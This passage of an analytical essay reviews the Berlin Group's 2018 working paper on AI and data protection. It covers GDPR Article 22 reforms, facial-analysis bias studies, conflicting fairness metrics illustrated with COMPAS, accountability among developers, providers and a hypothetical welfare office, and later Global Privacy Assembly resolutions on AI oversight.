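The Court's standard is more workable than the group's, but there is a case for taking "fully" seriously when the stakes are high. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argues that developers should use models that people can follow from the start, because an explanation added afterwards is an approximation and can be wrong. Her argument is persuasive for predicting reoffending, where a two-variable formula does as well as COMPAS, but much less so for diagnosing disease from scans, where simple models perform poorly.

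### Proposed changes to Article 22

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would make automated decisions easier to justify. At present, if a human could make a decision equally well, this can count against a company's claim that automation was necessary for a contract. Under the proposal, that alone would no longer defeat the claim. Turki describes a study in which the European Trade Union Institute applied the proposal to the Uber deactivations and concluded that Uber could have argued that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with drivers.

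The study also warns that a change to access requests could let an employer refuse a worker's request for data by arguing that the worker wanted evidence for an employment dispute. This could matter even more than the change to Article 22, because people often need an access request to find out how a system treated them. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber to disclose information about some of its automated systems after six drivers made such requests.

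EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the Commission would replace a prohibition with limited exceptions, and warns that automated decisions could become the default in credit and employment. The Council's negotiators partly agreed. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an April note, kept the prohibition but moved the looser test of necessity into recital 38, part of the law's preamble. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports that recital 38 in the next draft, from May, restated the right not to be subject to automated processing, with exceptions. A recital cannot override an article, but judges use recitals to interpret articles, so the April version would have given companies much of what the Commission had offered.

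The Parliament has yet to agree its position, so Article 22 still applies with its original wording.

### What Gender Shades measured

In paragraph 27, the Berlin Group calls bias "one of the major privacy challenges" of AI. Bias is linked to privacy through the GDPR's fairness principle, because people do not reasonably expect an organisation to use their data to discriminate against them.

The group's main evidence is *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and labelled each face by sex and skin type. They then submitted the photographs to commercial systems from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, which classified each face as male or female.

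| System | Error rate, darker-skinned women | Error rate, lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 0.3% |

Paragraph 28 is partly wrong about the study. The group calls the products "face recognition systems", but recognising a face means matching it to a particular person, and these systems only classified faces as male or female. The group also reports that the companies' training data consisted overwhelmingly of lighter-skinned people. Buolamwini and Gebru had no access to that data. They examined two public collections of photographs used as research benchmarks, and found that about 80% and 86% of the people in them were lighter-skinned. Unbalanced training data is a plausible cause of the errors, but the study didn't establish it. Finally, the error rate for darker-skinned women was over 30% in only two of the three systems.

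The general concern about face recognition was nevertheless justified. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (2019), Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka of the American standards agency NIST tested systems that do match faces to people. Many produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white ones.

*Gender Shades* also shows what outsiders can achieve without access to a system's inner workings. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had dropped to 1.5% and IBM's to 17%.

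### Why removing sensitive attributes fails

The group rightly warns in paragraph 29 that deleting race or sex from the data is not enough to prevent discrimination. It doesn't explain the reason, which is that other information can stand in for the deleted attribute.

Suppose a bank has 1,000 applicants, 450 of them from an ethnic minority. Of these 450, 400 live in the north of the city and 50 in the south. Of the other 550, 100 live in the north and 450 in the south. The bank's staff used to reject minority applicants unfairly, and the bank trains a model on their decisions after deleting ethnicity from the data. Living in the north predicts rejection in this data, so the model gives northerners lower scores. This affects 89% of the minority applicants and 18% of the others, even though the model has no data on ethnicity.

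A badly chosen goal can have the same effect. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied software that selected American patients for extra care. The software did not use race, but it predicted future medical costs as a substitute for medical need. The health system spent less on black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the software underestimated black patients' needs. Correcting this would have raised the share of black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

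The group proposes checking the results for discriminatory effects. But the bank can't compare results for two ethnic groups unless it knows or estimates who belongs to which. Deleting the sensitive attribute may therefore make discrimination harder to find without stopping it. The group doesn't mention that its proposed check can conflict with data minimisation. A similar conflict arises in paragraph 30, where the group observes that people who reveal little about themselves may be missing from the training data and suffer bias as a result. The obvious remedy is to collect more data about these people, despite the care they took to limit it.

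### Conflicting measures of fairness

Anyone checking a system's results must also choose what to count. In paragraph 19, the group reports that face recognition at London's Notting Hill carnival was "wrong 98% of the time", with 102 false alerts. That means 98% of the alerts were false. If the cameras had scanned 100,000 people's faces, only about 0.1% of those people would have set off a false alert.

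The group states in paragraph 31 that no system can be fair by every metric, but gives no source or proof. An example shows why the claim is broadly right. Suppose a system predicts reoffending in two groups of 1,000 people, and half of group A but only 20% of group B will reoffend. In both groups, the system flags 70% of those who will reoffend (the detection rate), and 70% of the people it flags do reoffend (the precision).

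| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Correctly flagged | 350 | 140 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 60 |
| Precision | 350/500 = 70% | 140/200 = 70% |
| Detection rate | 350/500 = 70% | 140/200 = 70% |
| False-positive rate | 150/500 = 30% | 60/800 = 7.5% |

The system treats the groups equally by the first two measures. But a person who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged in group A as in group B. If the developer raised group B's false-positive rate to 30% and kept its detection rate, the system would wrongly flag 240 people in group B, and its precision for that group would fall to 140/380, or 37%.

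Better engineering can't remove the conflict unless it removes the errors. If p is the share of a group that will reoffend, then

false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × detection rate

When precision and detection rates are the same for both groups, the false-positive rates can match only if p is also the same or the system flags nobody wrongly. The Berlin Group's claim should include these exceptions, but they are rare in practice.

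COMPAS had already caused a public dispute of this kind. *Machine Bias* (2016), by Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica, examined the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in one Florida county. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants but only 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, correctly replied that a higher-risk rating was about equally accurate for both groups: 63% of the black defendants with that rating reoffended, as did 59% of the white defendants.

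The group's solution is to tell users which metrics the developer chose. That is worth doing, but it doesn't settle which errors matter most. The false-positive rate seems more important when a defendant may go to jail than when a system selects someone for extra medical care.

### Whether biased data should stop development

In paragraph 32 of the working paper, the Berlin Group argues that even carefully selected data will reflect any bias in society. It concludes that a lack of unbiased data in a domain "should prevent the development of AI systems in that domain", because the systems will produce biased results.

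Taken literally, this would rule out most AI that deals with people. Records of lending, hiring, policing and medical care all reflect how people have treated one another, and so does the text that language models learn from. A developer could still build a system to find cracks in turbine blades, but such a system raises few privacy concerns. The group probably did not intend such a broad ban, since most of its recommendations are about how to build systems that use personal data.

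The argument is also incomplete, because biased data need not produce equally biased results. Developers can change what a model predicts, as Obermeyer and colleagues proposed, or improve the model after an outside test, as Microsoft did. In paragraph 68, the group calls for research into ways to "mitigate biases", which would be pointless if biased data always ruled out development.

The group also does not consider what happens if nobody builds the system. The decisions then stay with people, who may be more biased. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used New York bail records to simulate replacing judges' decisions with an algorithm's. They estimated that the algorithm could cut the number of people in jail by up to 42% with no increase in crime, while also reducing racial disparities. This was a simulation, and arrest records have their own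 biases, but it shows why biased data is not reason enough to prefer the existing practice.

One argument for the strict rule is that a biased model can lead every bank that uses it to reject the same kind of applicant, while a prejudiced loan officer affects only the applicants they meet.

Under the milder paragraph 69, developers should ensure "to the greatest extent possible" that training data is free from bias based on race, age, gender and other protected grounds. A developer could comply fully with paragraph 69 and still be unable to proceed under paragraph 32. The milder rule is better, but it doesn't stop a developer who has done everything possible from going ahead with a system that may still discriminate badly. The group would have done better to apply the ban in paragraph 32 to results instead of data. Developers could then work with imperfect records, but nobody could use a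 system whose discriminatory effects they could not measure or reduce to an acceptable level.

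## Accountability, the recommendations and the commissioners' declaration

Measuring a system's discriminatory effects is of little use unless an organisation is accountable for them. From paragraph 51 on, the working paper is mostly about which organisation that should be. The Berlin Group first adopts six principles from the commissioners' declaration (paragraphs 51 to 69), then divides the work among developers, providers, user organisations and data protection authorities (paragraphs 70 to 87).

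### The declaration and its critics

France's CNIL, Italy's Garante and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's institutions, wrote the International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners' *Declaration on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Another 14 authorities co-sponsored it, including the Norwegian authority and Canada's federal commissioner, who later abstained from the working paper.

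| Principle | What the commissioners ask for | Where the Berlin Group takes it up |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness and human rights | Data use that fits the original purpose; attention to effects on groups and society | Paragraph 52 |
| Vigilance and accountability | Audits, monitoring, impact assessments and shared responsibility | Paragraphs 53–56 |
| Transparency and intelligibility | Research on explainable AI; telling people when they are dealing with an AI system | Paragraphs 57–60 |
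| Responsible design | Privacy by default and by design | Paragraphs 62 and 63 |
| Individual empowerment | Rights to information, access, objection and erasure, and to challenge automated decisions | Paragraph 67 |
| Reducing bias | Research, accurate data and specific guidance | Paragraphs 68 and 69 |

The commissioners also set up a permanent working group to promote these principles and opened the text to public consultation until 15 February 2019. The conference's first report on that group, *Working Group on Ethics and Data protection in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), summarises the 17 submissions. All supported the principles in general, and eight came from businesses or their associations. The report counts the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL) separately, as an academic think tank, although CIPL is part of the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth. Eight Latin American non-governmental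 organisations sent a joint submission, and no submissions came from the Asia-Pacific region.

CIPL filed its comments on 25 January 2019 and, according to the legal news site Mondaq, proposed changes to all six principles. A paper by the German digital industry association Bitkom (2019) bears the same date. The Berlin Group had already adopted its working paper in November 2018, so neither could influence it, but many of their objections also apply to it.

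### What the Berlin Group changed

Most clauses of the declaration don't specify who should act. For example, the commissioners want "accountability of all relevant stakeholders" and investment in research, but don't name who should provide either. The Berlin Group names the people responsible and, in several places, also changes what they have to do.

The commissioners, for example, ask for "reasonable steps" to keep the data used in automated decisions accurate, up to date and as complete as possible. Paragraph 69 is stricter, as it calls for training data that is as free from bias as possible. This also covers accurate data that is biased because it records unfair past decisions.

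According to the summary in the conference's 2019 report, CIPL argued that developers need access to sensitive data, such as race and health, to avoid discrimination. Checks for bias do depend on such data, but the same argument could justify collecting almost anything about anyone. The commissioners' working group recognised this risk and planned an analysis, led by the Italian authority, of how demands to "eliminate" bias could undermine data minimisation.

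The Berlin Group is also stricter than the commissioners about transparency. The commissioners ask for meaningful information and accept that different audiences need different levels of it. The Berlin Group, in paragraph 67, wants the person affected to "fully understand" the reasoning. CIPL objected even to the declaration's milder request, arguing that nobody can explain in practice why certain complex algorithms reach a particular result. This objection is stronger against paragraph 67 than against the declaration. CIPL proposed human review, redress and feedback tools as alternatives, but redress is of little use to people who don't know what to contest.

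The working paper is weaker than the commissioners' declaration on harm to society. It leaves out harms that have no link to personal data, while the declaration asks for attention to the "collective impact on groups and on society at large" and accepts that certain uses of AI need boundaries. The working paper's narrower scope fits the view of Bitkom, which called effects on groups ambiguous and hard to assess, and questioned whether data protection authorities should take on the task. The Latin American organisations thought such effects were a pressing concern, and gave the example of biased databases that help decide which parts of a city the police treat as likely crime locations. Bitkom is right that "society at large" is vague, but its objection is weaker for effects on groups, because discrimination is a difference between groups and no one can detect it by looking at one person at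 a time.

Ethics is a bigger problem for the working paper, because it recommends independent ethics review (paragraph 63) despite excluding ethics from its scope. The commissioners' declaration, which was explicitly about ethics, had mentioned independent ethics committees only as one example of good governance. The Berlin Group adopted the idea without giving reviewers a standard to apply. A reviewer of a fraud-detection system, for example, will have to decide how many innocent people it may investigate for each fraud it finds, and data protection law doesn't set that number. Bitkom asked who would nominate the committees, which the working paper also leaves open. An organisation could therefore choose both the reviewers and the standard to get the result it wants.

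The working paper omits three of the commissioners' concerns: market concentration, liability and common international governance. The first two appear in the declaration's preamble and the third in its closing paragraphs, outside the six principles, so the Berlin Group may have copied only the principles.

Leaving out the call for international governance did little harm, since the commissioners had already made it. Leaving out liability is a greater loss, because the GDPR gives people a right to compensation for damage caused by unlawful processing. Bitkom wanted to keep liability out of data protection discussions, arguing that it belongs to civil law. Market concentration matters because the Berlin Group relies on organisations to make demands of their suppliers, and a small buyer can't demand much from a dominant seller. To address concentration, Bitkom wanted to relax competition law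 so that companies could cooperate more easily, while the Latin American organisations wanted accountability rules designed for an oligopoly.

### Why organisations must answer for results

In paragraphs 53 to 56, the Berlin Group argues that organisations, not algorithms, are accountable for what a system does. An algorithm can't pay compensation or obey a court order. People in organisations chose its purpose, its training data and the score above which somebody loses a benefit, so an official who says "the computer decided" is describing a decision the office made earlier.

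The group therefore wants organisations to document who is responsible for what, settle this in their contracts, and have their systems audited. With documented roles, an investigator can find out who made a particular choice. Without these contract terms, a supplier may treat everything the buyer needs to know as a trade secret. Audits are needed because a system may not behave as the documents describe.

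This is more definite than the declaration, where the commissioners refer to "collective and joint responsibility" along the whole chain of actors. If everyone is responsible, each actor can wait for another to act. But dividing responsibility is also difficult, as *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023) describes. One company's sensor may send data to another company's analytics system, which feeds a third company's decision-making system, and all three together produce the outcome.

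Suppose that each of three companies promises its customer 95% accuracy, that their errors are independent, and that any one error spoils the result. The share of correct results is then

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857

About 14% of the results are wrong, although all three companies have kept their promises. The organisation at the end of the chain has to test the combined system and needs contracts that allow this.

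### A welfare office buys a scoring system

An imaginary welfare office with 20,000 recipients shows how the duties fit together. To find people who receive too much money, the office buys a system that gives each recipient a risk score. The office then suspends payments to those with the highest scores until they prove they are entitled to the money.

*The developer* trained the model on old investigations from other cities. Under paragraph 70 it has to define its purpose clearly, and the wording matters. A model that predicts overpayment will also pick out people who misread a form, and an office that treats the score as a sign of fraud will accuse them of a crime. The developer should also use no more personal data than it needs (paragraph 71) and deal with bias (paragraph 69). If investigators used to concentrate on single mothers, the old files will include many overpaid single mothers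 and few other overpaid people.

*The provider* turns the model into a product and sells it. It may never see a recipient's file, but it has information the office can't get alone, such as which cities the training data came from and how often the model was wrong there. To meet the accountability requirements, the office should insist that the contract include this information and a right to have outsiders test the system. The office should also settle who corrects the model when the rules on benefits change. If the provider refuses, the office can buy from another provider, if one sells such a system.

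*The welfare office* has the most duties. It needs a legal basis (paragraph 76), which will normally be a statute, because people who depend on the money can't freely refuse consent. It has to keep its data accurate (paragraph 79), since a recipient's old address could make two people appear to be hiding a shared household. Before it gives the system medical records from disability claims, it has to consider whether checking for overpayments is compatible with the purpose for which people supplied the records (paragraph 80). It also has to leave out data it doesn't need (paragraph 81).

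When a recipient contests a decision, a person must review it (paragraph 83). For fully automated decisions, the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection authority, says organisations should record every decision, every challenge and every change of outcome. It also says they should amend the system if reviewers regularly reverse its decisions.

But challenges reveal only some of the errors. Suppose the office suspends 1,000 payments, 100 people contest the decision, and reviewers restore 40 of the payments. The office then re-examines a random 90 of the 900 uncontested cases and finds that 18 of those suspensions were wrong. That suggests about 180 wrong suspensions among the 900, or about 220 in total, of which human review on request corrected only 18%. People who are ill, frightened or unable to write a formal letter are probably less likely to complain, so the office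 can't rely on paragraph 83 without also doing the audits.

Review on request is also close to what the European Banking Federation asked for in the consultation. It wanted the commissioners to permit automated decisions but give people a right to request human review of significant ones. In the declaration, the right to challenge a decision is a fallback for cases where people have no right to avoid a solely automated one.

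*The data protection authority* can investigate the office after a complaint or on its own initiative. To do that well, it needs staff who can test a model, and many authorities have few. The commissioners' working group planned a survey of its members' expertise in 2019. The commissioners' conference later became the Global Privacy Assembly, whose *Working Group on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025) still listed a project to find out what auditing abilities the members had. The British, German and Kenyan authorities had agreed to take part, but nobody had volunteered to lead it, and the group moved the project to its next work plan.

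### Overlapping duties and weak enforcement

Several of these duties overlap, which is partly sensible. The developer should test for bias before selling the model, and the office should test again because its recipients may differ from those in the training data. The overlap becomes a problem when each assumes that the other's test is enough. The developer can say that it doesn't control how the office uses the score, and the office can say that it doesn't understand the model. Documenting roles helps only if the document assigns each test to somebody, including the test of the whole system in use.

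Organisations may also be able to avoid some recommendations because these apply only "where possible", and the organisation that has to comply is usually the first to judge what is possible. A full audit may be impossible for the office only because it signed a contract that forbids one. The accountability principle suggests a better reading, under which an organisation that omits a safeguard must show why it couldn't provide it and what it did instead.

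The working paper has no sanctions of its own, but under the GDPR a private company that controls the processing can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The GDPR's sanctions are weaker for the welfare office, because each EU member state may decide whether authorities can fine public bodies at all. An authority can still order the office to stop using the system, which would probably help recipients more than a fine paid from one public budget into another.

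The gap is widest for a provider that only supplies software and handles no personal data. The GDPR's preamble only encourages such providers to take data protection into account. The Berlin Group was therefore right to address providers separately, but it had almost no rules to enforce against them. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts duties directly on the providers of "high-risk" systems, including systems that public authorities use to decide who gets welfare benefits.

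### What came after

The Berlin Group returned to AI in its 2024 paper on large language models, the kind of general-purpose system it had set aside in paragraph 8 of the 2018 paper. The Global Privacy Assembly has been more active on AI. Its working group grew from 19 participating or interested delegations in 2019 to 38 listed member authorities in 2025, and has helped prepare a series of resolutions.

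The Global Privacy Assembly's two most relevant resolutions date from its September 2025 meeting in Seoul. Australia's commissioner submitted one of them, the *Resolution on the collection, use and disclosure of personal data* (2025), which is about training AI models. According to *GPA 2025* (2025), by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, the authorities declared that publicly available personal data isn't automatically lawful to use. They also want developers to consider whether they can train a model without personal data, and to guard against attempts to extract such data from it. The Berlin Group was less specific about public data in 2018, when developers had not yet trained chatbots on much of the web.

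Canada's federal commissioner submitted the Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI systems* (2025). The resolution adds a distinction missing from paragraph 83, between oversight, which can take place throughout a decision, and review, which may come only afterwards. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the authorities consider whether the overseer has real control, a clear role, enough knowledge and resources, and a chance to intervene in time. They also want organisations to judge overseers by whether they did the checking, not by the decision they reached.

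A reviewer at the welfare office would fail this test if she had five minutes per file and no power to restore a payment, or if her manager complained whenever she disagreed with the score. Paragraph 83 gives the recipient a human reviewer, and the 2025 resolution makes it much harder for the office to provide one whose review has no effect.

Neither resolution is binding. Both passed with one recorded abstention, by the US Federal Trade Commission. In July 2026 they were still among the newest entries on the Global Privacy Assembly's online list of *Adopted Resolutions*. The Assembly will next meet in Dubai in December 2026, according to Captain Compliance's *Global Privacy Assembly*. The European Data Protection Supervisor has published a separate joint statement on AI-generated images of real people, signed by 61 authorities.

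The Global Privacy Assembly's texts document the declaration's influence much better than the working paper's. In 2019 the commissioners' working group put the Canadian and Hong Kong authorities in charge of a statement on the accountability of human actors for AI. The Assembly based its 2020 accountability resolution on the declaration, that assignment and a survey of members. The declaration is cited in the first footnote of the Assembly's *Risks for Rights and Freedoms of Individuals Posed by Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2022), and the 2025 report traces the working group's mandate to the declaration.

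The evidence mostly shows that the working paper received attention. EPIC cited it in support of its own guidelines, and the trade publication Global Data Review covered it in *Berlin Group emphasises importance of data protection in AI and location tracking*. Neither the citation nor the article shows that a legislator or regulator changed a rule because of the paper.

Similar ideas in later texts are weak evidence of the working paper's influence, because they usually have another possible source. For instance, the Council of Europe's *Guidelines on artificial intelligence and data protection* encourage developers to consult independent committees of experts, much as paragraph 63 does. But the Council of Europe issued them in January 2019, more than three months before the working paper's official release, and the commissioners had already suggested ethics committees in the declaration.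 The 2025 warning about extracting personal data from models resembles paragraph 50, but researchers had already extracted such data from ChatGPT by then, so the authorities could have learned of the risk without the Berlin Group.
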